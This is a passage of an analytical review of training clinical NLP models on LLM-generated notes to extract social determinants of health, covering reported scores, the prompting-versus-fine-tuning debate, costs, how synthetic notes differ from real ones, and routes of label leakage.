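With synthetic sentences added, BERT's score fell by 0.06 on the first task and 0.09 on the second. These losses suggest that synthetic data can do harm, but they rest on very few cases. On the adverse task, BERT's score fell from 0.67 to 0.37 for housing, which had four test sentences, and from 0.60 to 0.40 for transport, which had six. These two categories account for practically all of the net loss. Guevara and colleagues report p-values below 0.01 even for changes of 0.01, probably because they compared thousands of random resamples of the same test set. The confidence intervals are more informative. For BERT on the adverse task, they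 overlap widely, running from 0.55 to 0.73 without synthetic sentences and from 0.45 to 0.67 with them.

The researchers also tested their best models on new groups of patients. For immunotherapy patients in the same hospital system, adding synthetic sentences to the training data raised macro-F by 0.01 on one task and 0.03 on the other. For MIMIC-III patients at a different hospital, it lowered macro-F by 0.02 on both. Each of these changes is too small to mean much on its own. Moving to another hospital lowered scores far more. The FLAN-T5-XXL model trained with synthetic sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.55, and the added sentences did not reduce this drop.

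For a hospital with a small budget, the most useful result is that synthetic sentences reduced the number of real labels needed. Guevara and colleagues gradually removed real sentences from the training data of FLAN-T5-XL. Without synthetic sentences, the model's performance began to drop after they had removed 10% to 20% of the real ones. With synthetic sentences, it did not drop until they had removed about half. A hospital could thus have avoided labelling roughly 15,000 sentences, but it would still have needed some real labels, since training on synthetic sentences alone did not produce good models.

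That last result matters because Mitra and colleagues trained on real notes in the second stage of every experiment on MIMIC-SBDH and VA-SBDH. Their gains therefore apply to hospitals that already have labelled notes. The evidence from Guevara and colleagues is discouraging for hospitals without them, although GPT-4's longer notes might work better than GPT-3.5's sentences.

### The dispute over prompting and small datasets

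A large model can also read the real notes itself. In zero-shot prompting, it receives only instructions, such as category definitions. In few-shot prompting, it also receives a few labelled examples. Neither method requires training, so neither needs a large set of labelled notes, real or synthetic.

Gabriel and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on as few as 40 to 100 real examples, with and without synthetic notes. In a letter responding to the study, *Large language models for identifying social determinants of health*, Wang (2025) argued that a GPT model with a few examples in its prompt might do better than any RoBERTa model trained on so little data. RoBERTa's best results had come from training sets of thousands of examples. The study also lacked a separate validation set for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and one of its models did worse than guessing, so its baselines may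 have been poorly trained.

Wang also suggested that synthetic data might not help a larger version of RoBERTa once it had around 300 real examples. He cited earlier work in which other ways of expanding the training set gave RoBERTa little benefit once it had 500 real examples. He added that synthetic data helps less than real data, especially when the language model writes it without examples to imitate, as GPT-3.5 did here.

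Gabriel (2025), in *Reply to Wang*, agreed that prompting might exceed the performance in his study, but cautioned that privacy rules keep medical records out of the training data of many large models, so these models may not have learned how clinicians write. On the fading benefit, he answered that the earlier work used methods such as back translation (machine-translating a text into another language and back), and that a language model can produce more varied text. He also argued that synthetic data works better for objective labels than for subjective ones, and that homelessness and domestic violence are fairly objective. But he conceded that his team hadn't measured how much synthetic data it takes for the benefit to level off, and called such an experiment important.

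The results of Mitra and colleagues support Wang's point that synthetic notes help less as real examples increase, provided the examples are counted by category. Synthetic notes greatly improved Mamba's performance on homelessness, which had 41 real examples, but barely improved it on the other factors, which each had at least 553. RoBERTa also improved on those other factors, but its baseline may have been undertrained, a criticism Wang made of the earlier study. Gabriel's point about objective labels applies better to homelessness than to SBDH in general, since the two experts who reviewed Synth-SBDH agreed on only 77.80% of labels.

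### How well large models extract social factors directly

When Wang and Gabriel wrote, there was little evidence on real notes. Guevara and colleagues had compared their models with GPT-4 only on 480 synthetic sentences, all of which mentioned a social factor. For detecting any mention, GPT-4 with ten examples in its prompt had a macro-F of 0.88, compared with 0.92 for their best fine-tuned model. For adverse mentions, GPT-4 scored 0.90 and their best fine-tuned model 0.86. The comparison for any mention was hardly neutral, because the fine-tuned model had trained on other sentences written by GPT-3.5, which also wrote the test sentences. Their best model for adverse mentions had trained only on real sentences.

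In *SBDH-Reader*, Gu, He and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o to extract employment, housing, marital status and the use of alcohol, tobacco and drugs from real notes. They refined the prompt on 7,225 notes from MIMIC-III, then applied it to 971 notes from 437 patients at their own medical centre in Texas. On the Texas notes, macro-F was between 0.94 and 0.98 for the six categories. For adverse factors as a whole, precision was 0.98 and recall 0.97.

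These scores are far above those of Guevara and colleagues, but the task was easier. The Texas patients all had heart failure, and the researchers used keywords to select notes with social information. GPT-4o was given only the social history sections, where such information is concentrated. In an earlier version of the paper by Gu and colleagues, the macro-F for housing was only 0.85 because GPT-4o labelled the patient as having a home in 115 of the 810 notes that didn't mention one. This error would not stop a hospital from finding homeless patients, but it would distort estimates of how often doctors ask about housing.

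On the MIMIC-SBDH notes, GPT-4o had an F-score of 0.89 for adverse factors overall. RoBERTa's micro-F after both training stages was 0.91 on a test portion of the same collection. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the categories differ and Gu and colleagues corrected some labels. Still, a small trained model may perform about as well as a much larger prompted one on notes like those it trained on. Part of its advantage may come from learning the collection's peculiar rules, such as counting retired patients as unemployed, which raises its test score but doesn't make it more useful for patients.

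*Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records* compared seven newer OpenAI models with a rule-based system, which searches for listed phrases and applies hand-written rules for things like negation. The task was to identify seven broad domains and 23 finer subcategories in 226 test segments from a large hospital group in Boston. The rule-based system had a precision of 0.96 for the domains but a recall of only 0.68. For instance, it did not label "patient needs WIC" as food insecurity because WIC, an American food programme, was not on its phrase list.

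With five examples in the prompt, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini both reached a macro-F of 0.89 for the domains. Another small model, o4-mini, did best on the subcategories, with 0.88. It scored 0.87 without any examples, so the instructions alone were almost enough. Examples written by a GPT model worked about as well as real ones, and they require much less synthetic text than a training set of thousands of notes. Combining the rules with several GPT prompts raised the macro-F for the domains to 0.92.

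The models' mistakes resemble those that GPT-4 made in labelling Synth-SBDH. The models sometimes inferred too much from weak evidence, ignored a definition in the prompt or mistook a past problem for a current one. The test overstates how much they would find in complete records, because the researchers selected the segments with the keyword rules and the models never received mentions that the rules missed. In a further test on 500 unselected segments, the models produced few false positives, but only 42 of those segments contained a social factor.

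Prompting works less well in some other settings. *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* reports poor to moderate zero-shot results for 109 psychiatric concepts in Spanish notes. Many of these concepts are symptoms that require clinical judgement, so they are probably harder to recognise than homelessness. A hospital that works in another language or needs unusual categories should test a prompted model on its own notes before deciding not to train a model.

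Hospitals have begun to use direct extraction. *Deploying an AI-Based Social Needs Extraction Engine* (Raths, 2026) describes a system at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital that uses generative AI to search the coded fields and free text of the record for 22 kinds of social and behavioural need. The system also matches patients with services and can help complete about 20 referral forms. Social workers review the assessments and proposed services before any recommendation reaches a patient. This review limits the harm from false alarms, but social workers are less likely to notice needs that the system missed.

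### Cost, privacy and local computing

Prompting is cheaper than training for a small number of notes. *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records* gives a cost per segment of $0.005 for GPT-5-mini, $0.008 for o4-mini and $0.029 for GPT-5. Processing a thousand segments with o4-mini would cost $8, about the price of one expert annotation in VA-SBDH.

The cost comparison depends on volume. Processing a million segments with o4-mini would cost about $8,000, or half that at the discounted rate for work that can wait. It would take 102 days one segment at a time, although a hospital could process many in parallel. A small fine-tuned model costs almost nothing per note once it is running. Mitra and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for classification on real notes in about 35 minutes on a single graphics processor. The main expense is the labelled notes. At the price of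 VA-SBDH, $8,000 would buy about 900 annotations, a quarter of the number in the MIMIC-SBDH training set. Both approaches also need some labelled real notes for testing.

Privacy concerns no longer rule out large models, but they still limit who can use them. Gu and colleagues used a cloud service whose contract prevents OpenAI from accessing the notes, and the Boston group had a similar arrangement. A large medical centre can negotiate such a contract more easily than a rural clinic can.

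Saha and Edgcomb (2026), in *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, explain how clinical teams can instead run open-weight models locally and extract information from mental health notes without training them. They list inconsistent output formats and hard-to-reproduce results as remaining obstacles. Hardware is another obstacle. Even in compressed form, Llama 3 8B needed about 15 times as much graphics memory as RoBERTa in the tests on VA-SBDH and cost nearly twice as much to run.

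Small trained models are therefore still useful where there are many notes, little computing power or no suitable cloud contract. But they still do worse on factors with few training examples, a weakness that synthetic notes are meant to remedy. Bazoge and colleagues fine-tuned FLAN-T5-large on real French notes and got F-scores above 0.80 for well-documented factors such as tobacco use and living conditions, but lower scores for factors with few examples or very varied wording, including housing and income.

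Even there, a hospital has an alternative to synthetic notes. It could have a large model label a sample of its real notes, then train a small model on those labels and run it locally, as *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records* suggests. At o4-mini's price, the $90 that Mitra and colleagues spent on generating Synth-SBDH would pay for labels on about 11,000 real segments. The labels would contain systematic errors, as GPT-4's do, and the hospital would have to find enough segments that mention rare factors. It also couldn't share the labelled notes freely, as it could synthetic ones. But the small model would learn from the abbreviations, fragments and habits of the clinicians whose notes it will later process.

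## How the generated notes differ from real ones

GPT-4's notes are shorter and tidier than a clinician's, and social factors take up much more of the text. Training on real notes afterwards can correct for some of these differences. The most serious differences are in content. The synthetic notes rarely include a statement that a patient doesn't have a problem, and they almost always describe one, so a model trained on them may raise too many false alarms.

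### Length and style

| Dataset | Words per example | Annotations per example | Words per text span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synth-SBDH | 13.7 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| MIMIC-SBDH | 35.1 | – | – |
| VA-SBDH | 47.4 | 2.3 | 1.35 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the approximate number of marked words per example. This is 6.5 of 13.7 words (almost half) in Synth-SBDH, compared with about 3 of 47 (one in 15) in VA-SBDH. The synthetic notes therefore give a named entity recognition model little training in ignoring irrelevant text.

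The style differs too. Here are two invented notes with the same content:

- "The patient has been living in a homeless shelter for three months and no longer drinks alcohol."
- "SHx: undomiciled x3mo, [redacted] shelter. EtOH: quit."

"SHx" means social history and "EtOH" means alcohol. GPT-4 usually writes like the first note, while many clinicians write like the second. Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions and seeds, which are based on veterans' notes, do not fully capture abbreviations, redactions and bullet points.

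Generated notes may differ from real ones because the models' training data lacked real records. For *Almost Clinical* (2026), Sharoff, Baker and colleagues had two small open-weight models write over 100,000 mental health records. A professor of mental health nursing on the team examined 192 of them and found that the structure and terminology were mostly right, but that some of the wording was unlikely to occur in a real record and the texts lacked clinical detail. The researchers suspect that the models imitated research papers, teaching materials and psychiatrists' court reports. This is one expert's assessment of models much smaller than GPT-4, but GPT-4's training data probably included few private records either.

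Models also tidy up the text when they rewrite real notes. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had three open-weight models rewrite the MIMIC notes. The new versions were shorter overall but had longer sentences and more general terms. The models sometimes misread shorthand, for instance mistaking blood pressure for breathing rate, and made up names and dates where the originals had redactions. The prompt included a request for "high-quality" language, which probably encouraged the tidying.

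It is less clear how much style matters for training. Liu and colleagues used different prompts to change the style considerably, with little effect on how well models trained on the notes made predictions about patients. But they also tested those models on rewritten notes, so the result doesn't apply to a switch from synthetic to real text. *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text* (2025), a systematic review, reports that incoherent text was still useful for training, but that a lack of diversity affected results.

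Human judgements of realism are also unreliable. In *LusoClin* (2026), a study of synthetic Portuguese notes, evaluators classified only 9% of the synthetic notes as real, but also classified 67% of the genuine notes as synthetic. The 67% is based on very few notes, as evaluators misjudged two of three genuine notes in each of the outpatient and nursing groups.

Researchers can instead measure perplexity, which is high when the words in a text are hard for a language model to predict. *Large Language Model Empowered Privacy-Protected Framework for PHI Annotation in Clinical Notes* (2025) reports that real notes had higher perplexity and a richer vocabulary than a mixture of synthetic notes. That fits the invented pair above, since "x3mo" is harder to predict than "for three months".

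### Few denials

The experts included many annotations with presence "no" in the seeds, but GPT-4 wrote few of its own.

| Category | Presence "no" in the seeds | Presence "no" in the training notes |
|---|---|---|
| Substance abuse | 4 of 9 | 125 of 842 (15%) |
| Housing insecurity | 5 of 15 | 33 of 696 (5%) |
| All others | 16 of 81 | 137 of 8,484 (2%) |
| Total | 25 of 105 (24%) | 295 of 10,022 (2.9%) |

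Negated mentions are scarce even though 13 of the 45 seeds contain a negated annotation, so about 98% of the prompts included at least one. The prompt called for "mentions of SBDH" without specifying how many should be negative, and GPT-4 seems to have treated this mainly as a request for problems. Substance abuse may be an exception because "denies alcohol, tobacco or drugs" is a stock phrase in medical writing.

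The training set has 602 notes that affirm a housing problem and at most 33 that deny one. A model that ignored the word "denies" and relied only on words such as "homeless" would still label about 95% of these notes correctly. Training would therefore do little to teach it the difference, and it might label "denies homelessness" as housing insecurity.

This is an inference, because Mitra and colleagues did not report a separate test on denials. A model may also have learned about negation in its earlier training, or may apply what it learns from "denies alcohol" to housing. After its second stage of training, which used real notes, RoBERTa wrongly flagged only one of the 1,388 patients without a housing problem in the MIMIC-SBDH test set. It is not known how many of those patients' notes contained a denial of homelessness.

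The risk is greater for a hospital that uses a model straight after the synthetic stage. A model that flagged notes based only on the word "homeless" would have wrongly flagged 36 of the 100 notes that Hatef and colleagues checked.

Explicitly asking for 100 denials in each of the 15 categories would cost around $15, at about one cent per note. The hospital would have to relax the duplicate filter, which can discard a denial because it closely resembles an affirmative note. The hospital should also ask for indirect denials such as "lives with wife", since Gabriel and colleagues' request for denials of homelessness produced some very stilted sentences.

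### No notes without a social factor

In the real training notes of Guevara and colleagues, 28,992 of 29,869 sentences (97.1%) mention none of their six social factors. For Synth-SBDH, GPT-4 was instructed to mention at least one of 15 factors in every note. A denial counts as a mention, so some notes have no positive label. If GPT-4 followed the instruction, this is true of at most 295 of the 6,136 training notes (5%). The 4,917 real training notes in MIMIC-SBDH have 3,632 positive labels, so at least 1,285 notes (26%) have none, even though all the notes come from social history sections.

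A model that has rarely been trained on irrelevant text may find social factors where there are none, and even a low rate of such errors matters when the factors are rare. If p is the share of sentences with a factor, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate (the share of sentences without a factor that the model flags), then:

Precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose 300 of 10,000 sentences mention a social factor and the model finds 270 of them, a recall of 90%.

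| False-positive rate | False alarms among 9,700 sentences | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 485 | 36% |
| 1% | 97 | 74% |
| 0.3% | 29 | 90% |

With a false-positive rate of 5%, almost two thirds of the flagged sentences are false alarms. The same model would have 95% precision on a test set where half the sentences mention a factor, so a balanced test would not reveal this problem.

Bazoge and colleagues observed this kind of failure when they trained a model only on social history sections from real French notes, then applied it to 400 full notes about patients with tuberculosis or a motor neurone disease.

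| Text given to the model | Precision | Recall | Macro-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social history sections only | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Full notes | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

For physical activity, precision on the full notes was only 0.03. The training text was real, so an artificial style can't be the cause. The full notes were much longer than the training sections, which may account for part of the drop. Using only the social history sections would have avoided most of the false positives, but it would have missed 123 of the 665 annotations in these notes (18.5%).

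When asked for sentences without social content, GPT-3.5 could not write good ones, so the synthetic test that Guevara and colleagues used for GPT models could not measure false alarms on irrelevant text. GPT-3.5 did write such sentences by accident. The researchers reviewed 538 sentences that were meant to express a social factor and found that 58 expressed none. If the unreviewed training sentences had the same error rate, about 190 of the 1,800 had a label that the text didn't support.

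A hospital can more easily get irrelevant text from its own unlabelled notes. At the rate in the Boston notes, 10,000 random sentences would include about 290 that mention a social factor, and a keyword search could remove many of these. The hospital could then treat the rest as negative examples without paying annotators to read them all, but it could not share the resulting training set as freely as Synth-SBDH.

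### Evened-out frequencies

Factors that are rare in real notes are also more common in GPT-4's. In the Synth-SBDH training set, the most frequent category has 3.4 times as many annotations as the least frequent, compared with 23 times in VA-SBDH. Food insecurity accounts for 5.2% of the synthetic annotations and 0.7% of those from veterans' notes.

The difference is similar for GPT-3.5. Housing appears in 14.4% of the 480 synthetic sentences that Guevara and colleagues kept after their review, compared with 2.3% of the 877 real training sentences with a social factor.

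This balance helps a model recognise rare factors, but it also makes the model too ready to predict them. Bayes' rule gives an approximate correction, using odds (the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen):

Corrected odds = model's odds × (real base odds / synthetic base odds)

The base odds are the odds that a random note has the factor. In the synthetic training set, 602 of 6,136 notes have housing insecurity, so the base odds are 602/5,534, or 0.109. In MIMIC-SBDH, 41 of 4,917 notes have it, so the base odds are 0.0084. If the model assigns an ambiguous note a 50% probability of housing insecurity, its odds are 1. Correcting for the difference in base odds multiplies this by 0.0084/0.109, which gives odds of 0.077, or a probability of about 7%.

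The formula assumes that notes with housing problems look the same in both collections, and that notes without them do too. This is only roughly true, but the formula still shows why a cut-off of 50% may be far too low for a model trained only on synthetic notes. Training on real notes afterwards should reduce the problem.

### Current or past

The prompt required GPT-4 to label every factor as "current" or "history", even when the note didn't indicate which applied. The expert reviewers noticed several such cases. In an invented note such as "Patient reports domestic violence and legal problems", either problem could be ongoing or long over. A full record would often make this clear through a date, a heading or an earlier entry, but a 14-word note seldom has room for any of these.

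The two values also do not cover future problems. In one seed, a veteran "will be homeless at discharge", and the experts labelled this as current housing insecurity. That label makes sense for a social worker, who has to act before the patient leaves, but it teaches a model to treat an expected problem as an existing one.

The label "unclear" never appears in the training notes, though the experts could choose it in their review. A model trained to predict the period would have to guess, as GPT-4 did, and a clinician could not tell from the label that it was a guess. A hospital generating its own notes could add "unclear" and "expected" to the prompt and include seeds for both.

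### Repetition that the filter misses

The duplicate filter compares only wording, so a hundred differently worded notes about patients in shelters could all pass, while the dataset might have no notes about patients who sleep in a car or on a friend's sofa.

In *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction*, Lehmann and Werthebach (2026) show how narrow the content of generated notes can become. They generated German discharge letters to test software that removes patients' names and other identifying details. A program randomly draws a patient profile and the letter's style, length and structure before the language model writes the letter. For comparison, they also had the model write 100 letters without a profile.

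| Measure | With a profile | Without a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| Distinct ages | 61 | 14 |
| Entropy of surnames (bits) | 6.52 | 3.14 |
| Standard deviation of length (characters) | 4,795 | 468 |

Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences each text shares with the others, so a lower score means more varied wording. An entropy of 3.14 bits corresponds to about nine equally common surnames, and 6.52 bits to about 92. Without profiles, all 100 letters were about heart patients and used only 13 diagnostic codes in total. Synth-SBDH is probably less repetitive than those letters, because its prompts had changing seeds and covered 15 categories.

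The synthetic letters vary more in wording than real discharge summaries, but this doesn't make them more realistic. Self-BLEU, which is higher when texts repeat each other's wording, was 0.014 for the full synthetic set and 0.060 for real summaries from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. Clinicians use stock phrases, and a model needs to learn them. A language model rated both kinds of text for realism on six aspects, and the average scores out of 5 were 2.1 to 3.4 for the synthetic letters and 4.4 to 5.0 for the MIMIC-IV summaries. Synthetic letters scored lower the more unusual the sampled cases were.

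### Planning the notes in advance

The same approach could address several of the gaps in Synth-SBDH. Before each call to the model, a program could randomly choose the factor, whether it is present, its period, the type of note and the amount of shorthand. It could also request some notes with no social factor. The hospital would then know how many notes it had requested that deny a factor and how many that mention none.

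Changing the type of note changes the language. In the records that Sharoff and colleagues generated, 83% to 89% of the clauses in care plans described actions, compared with 61% to 67% in assessments, letters and referrals.

The hospital would still have to check the notes, because language models add details that nobody requested. Lehmann and Werthebach discarded 91 of 1,150 letters (7.9%) because their checks found possible unlabelled personal details. The most common invented detail was an age, usually in letters whose plan didn't include one. Similarly, a model could add a supportive wife or a drinking habit to a note meant to have no social factor.

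*SynthEHR-Eviction* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied some of these ideas to eviction. The team, which includes three of the Synth-SBDH researchers, defined separate categories for absent, pending and past evictions. Experts helped refine the prompts, and the language model wrote extra examples for categories that had too few. Qwen2.5-7B, one open-weight model trained on the resulting data, reached a macro-F of 0.94 for eviction status on test notes from MIMIC-IV, compared with 0.88 for GPT-4o with an optimised prompt.

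This result is more encouraging than the poor ones Guevara and colleagues got with synthetic sentences alone, because the training set contained only synthetic notes. The score reflects the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much the "absent" category contributed. The test also provides little information about false alarms in ordinary use. Yao and colleagues tested whether models could detect any mention of eviction on a balanced set of notes, but eviction terms occur in fewer than one in 1,000 MIMIC records.

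A hospital could imitate its local style by writing seeds in its own shorthand or having a model rewrite its real notes. Liu and colleagues tested rewriting on diagnostic codes that appeared only ten times in their data. Adding rewritten notes to the training set raised micro-F on real notes for these codes from 0.04 to 0.10, which is still very low.

Rewriting can also lose the brief mentions that matter for SBDH. In a small sample of notes longer than 2,000 words, one model preserved 31% of the facts when it rewrote each note whole and 79% when it worked in passages of about 150 words. Working in passages produced slightly more unsupported statements because the model lacked the surrounding context. Rewritten notes also lack the privacy advantage of Synth-SBDH, so a hospital would have to protect them like the originals.

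## Label leakage and inflated test scores

Gabriel and colleagues inserted sentences written by GPT-3.5 into existing patient notes and trained a classifier on the resulting notes to detect homelessness. On synthetic notes held back for testing, the classifier had a perfect AUC of 1.00. On real notes, it scored 0.58 for MIMIC-III and 0.64 for the researchers' own hospital in San Diego, where guessing would give 0.50 on either set. A drop this large suggests label leakage, meaning that the synthetic notes contain clues to the right answer that real notes lack.

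The researchers also trained classifiers on real MIMIC-III notes and on both kinds of notes together. They did the same for food insecurity and domestic violence. The table gives the AUC of each RoBERTa classifier.

| Factor | Training notes | Synthetic test | MIMIC-III test | Hospital test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homelessness | Synthetic | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Homelessness | MIMIC-III | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
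| Homelessness | Both | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Food insecurity | Synthetic | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Food insecurity | MIMIC-III | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Food insecurity | Both | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Domestic violence | Synthetic | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Domestic violence | MIMIC-III | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Domestic violence | Both | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The AUC is safer to use here than the F-score. Gabriel and colleagues report the same three F-scores (1.00, 0.003 and 0.68) for homelessness as for domestic violence in the classifiers trained on synthetic notes, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

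### What the classifiers may have learned

The team inserted an affirming sentence into 100 of the 790 notes and a denial into 40, and left 650 unchanged. Imagine a classifier that recognises inserted sentences by their style but doesn't understand them. It would rank the 100 positive notes above the 650 unchanged ones and level with the 40 denials. With a tie counting as half, its AUC would be:

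(650 + 0.5 × 40) / 690 = 0.97

A classifier with almost no ability to recognise homelessness in a real note could still get a perfect score of 1.00 on these generated notes. It would only have to separate sentences that affirm homelessness from sentences that deny it, and phrases such as "the absence of" would make that easy.

The drop may have other causes, since models often do worse at a new hospital even when trained on real notes. The homelessness classifier trained on MIMIC-III fell by 0.28, from 0.97 on that collection to 0.69 in San Diego. The classifier trained on synthetic notes fell by 0.36, so much of its drop may have nothing to do with GPT-3.5.

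The classifier trained on MIMIC-III scored only 0.41 on the synthetic notes, which makes it less likely that GPT-3.5's sentences are also easier to classify because they are more explicit. Explicit sentences should have been easy for that classifier too, and even a search for "homeless" and "housing" would probably have scored much higher.

Note length may also have affected the scores. The researchers cut notes to about 512 tokens, which would have removed any later mention. Truncation can't explain the 0.58 on MIMIC-III, because the classifier trained on MIMIC-III scored 0.97 on the same notes, but it may matter more for the San Diego notes.

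Leakage alone doesn't explain the domestic violence scores. The classifier trained on synthetic notes scored 0.87 in San Diego, so it must have learned something useful. Its score of 0.32 on MIMIC-III may come from how the test notes were chosen. The researchers found candidate notes by searching for "violence" or "abuse", so many notes without domestic violence probably mention alcohol or drug abuse. A classifier that reacted to the word "abuse" would rank those notes too high.

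Some of the scores are also imprecise. The San Diego test for homelessness has 50 positive patients, so the score of 0.64 has a margin of error of about 0.08. The MIMIC-III test for food insecurity has only nine positive notes among 150, so the score of 0.54 has a margin of about 0.20.

### Wang's objection about tuning

Wang criticised the training partly because the AUC for food insecurity was 0.13, far worse than guessing. The researchers found 19 notes in MIMIC-III by searching for "lack of food" and "access to food". The training and test sets together have 19 positive notes, so every note the search found seems to count as positive. If so, searching for the same two phrases would have separated the test notes almost perfectly, which makes the low score even stranger. The classifier was trained on only ten positive examples and may have ranked the notes by something irrelevant, such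 as their length.

Wang wrote that the team left important settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, at default or fixed values. Gabriel and colleagues had reported optimising the learning rate, batch size and other settings, and using the best model from ten passes, but they described only a training and a test portion. If they chose the best model by its score on the test notes, that choice would itself have inflated the score. In his reply, Gabriel discussed prompting and the value of synthetic data but not the tuning or the 0.13.

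The objection about poor tuning matters most for the study's main conclusion, that combining synthetic and real notes works best. If the classifiers trained on only one kind of note were undertrained, the combination may look better than it is. Poor tuning is a less convincing explanation for the perfect scores on synthetic notes, since a badly tuned model could reach 1.00 only if the test was very easy.

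### Six routes of leakage

Inserted sentences are one of several ways synthetic data can leak the label. The table lists the main ones, how strong the evidence is for each, and how to test for them.

| Route | Evidence | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Category names and stock phrases | Demonstrated in other text by the same version of GPT-4, possible in Synth-SBDH | Mask the words |
| Inserted sentences that stand out | Likely in Gabriel and colleagues' notes, but untested | Predict which sentences are synthetic |
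| Near-copies in training and test sets | Demonstrated on other benchmarks, possible in Synth-SBDH | Search for copies across the split |
| Seeds that shape both sets | Certain in Synth-SBDH, with an unknown effect on scores | Reserve some seeds for the test set |
| GPT models tested on GPT sentences | Certain in Guevara and colleagues' study, with no clear sign of an advantage | Compare sentences by different writers |
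| Test notes seen in pretraining | Certain for some clinical models, possible for GPT-4 | Test on private notes |

### Category names and stock phrases

Several Synth-SBDH seeds contain the exact name of a category they are labelled with, such as "food insecurity", "housing insecurity" or "substance abuse". If the notes GPT-4 generated from them do too, an extraction model could score well on synthetic notes by matching names, but miss a real note containing the phrase "nothing in the fridge". Mitra and colleagues don't report how many generated notes contain a category name, but anyone could count them because the dataset is public.

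*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) shows how strong such clues can be in a different task. The study used the same version of GPT-4 as Synth-SBDH, along with two open-weight models. Each model received a sentence and wrote three more: one that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that might be true. The researchers then trained BERT to identify which of the three kinds each new sentence was, without showing it the original. If the wording gave no clues, accuracy should be close to one in three. It was 72% for sentences written by people and between 86% and 96% for those written by the models.

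Individual words revealed the labels. When asked to contradict a sentence, GPT-4 often wrote that somebody was "swimming in a pool", a phrase that occurs more than 10,000 times in its 133,629 training pairs. Using only ten words, a simple classifier was right more than 60% of the time on each model's sentences, but barely better than guessing on human-written ones.

Proebsting and Poliak nevertheless agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300, slightly more than the 92.7% for the human dataset. An expert review of labels, like the one for Synth-SBDH, would therefore not have revealed the problem.

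To find such words, they calculated how often each word occurs with each label:

p(label | word) = texts with both the word and the label / texts with the word

They then listed the words for which this share was at least 0.8. In Synth-SBDH, "shelter" would presumably have a high share for housing insecurity, as it should. A word is a concern if its share is high in synthetic notes but much lower in real notes. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to automate the search. A language model reads training texts without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each with a rule that a program can check. Editing the texts then shows whether a pattern changes the classifier's output.

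A simpler test is masking, in which the researcher replaces the suspicious words with a blank and measures how far the score falls. Synth-SBDH also allows a stricter version, which masks all the annotated evidence, because every annotation has an exact text span. With both spans masked, the note about domestic violence and a shelter becomes "Patient was a ___ and ___." If a model still predicts housing insecurity for such notes more often than the label's overall frequency justifies, it is using clues outside the annotated spans. Some of these clues may be legitimate, since social problems tend to occur together.

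In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether patients used drugs, based on real social histories from MIMIC-III, and counted how often the models wrongly reported current or past use. Llama 3.1 70B, without examples in its prompt, made this error in 66.2% of notes about patients who drank or used to drink, compared with 28.8% of the other notes. After the researchers removed mentions of alcohol, the rate in the first group fell to 55.2%.

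Mentions of alcohol thus caused some of the errors, but removing those mentions closed less than a third of the gap between the two groups, so something else in the drinkers' notes must also have caused errors. A smaller Llama model fine-tuned on real notes did better. Its error rate for drinkers was 32.4%, falling to 26.9% after masking.

Real notes can contain shortcuts too. *Natural Language Processing for Automated Classification of Cleft and Craniofacial Procedures* reports that a classifier trained on surgeons' notes relied on phrases such as "wish proceed" that reflect a template or a surgeon's habits. A masking test on synthetic notes is more informative if the researcher repeats it on real ones.

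The standard test with Synth-SBDH would not catch a model that mistakes drinkers for drug users, the error that Sakib and colleagues studied. The dataset puts alcohol, tobacco and illicit drugs in one substance abuse category, so the model would still get the label right.

### Inserted sentences

Gabriel and colleagues didn't test whether their classifiers were detecting homelessness or just the presence of inserted sentences. A second classifier, trained to predict which sentences in a note came from GPT-3.5, could help test this. If it succeeds even on sentences about neutral subjects, the style alone is enough to identify them.

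A more direct experiment would insert a GPT-3.5 sentence into every note, about homelessness in the positive notes and about something harmless, such as diet or hobbies, in the rest. The presence of an inserted sentence would then no longer indicate the label. If the AUC on synthetic notes stayed at 1.00 and the score on real notes rose, the change would have made the classifier learn the subject of the sentences. Generating the extra sentences would cost very little.

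The same clue may exist in the training data of Guevara and colleagues, who added 1,800 synthetic sentences to real ones. Every synthetic sentence was labelled with a social factor, compared with about 3% of the real ones. A model could therefore learn that text in GPT-3.5's style usually mentions a social factor. This could inflate its score on synthetic notes, but would not on real notes, which lack that style.

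Synth-SBDH avoids this problem because neither of its two training stages mixes synthetic and real notes, so the model can't use the difference between them to predict the label.

The style of the training text can also leave traces in a trained model. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (2025) describes how to detect whether a classifier was trained on generated text by comparing it with reference classifiers trained on real and on synthetic text. Such an audit could help a hospital that downloads a model without knowing what data it was trained on.

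### Near-copies on both sides of the split

The duplicate filter for Synth-SBDH keeps paraphrases, and Mitra and colleagues split the notes at random after filtering. The training set may therefore contain "Patient lost his job and cannot pay rent" while the test set contains "After losing his job, patient cannot pay rent". A model could then label the test note correctly partly because it was trained on a paraphrase of it.

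The training set contains 70% of the notes, so if a test note has one paraphrase elsewhere in the dataset, there is about a 70% chance that the model trained on that paraphrase. If it has three, the chance that at least one is in the training set is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. The number of test notes with such paraphrases is unknown.

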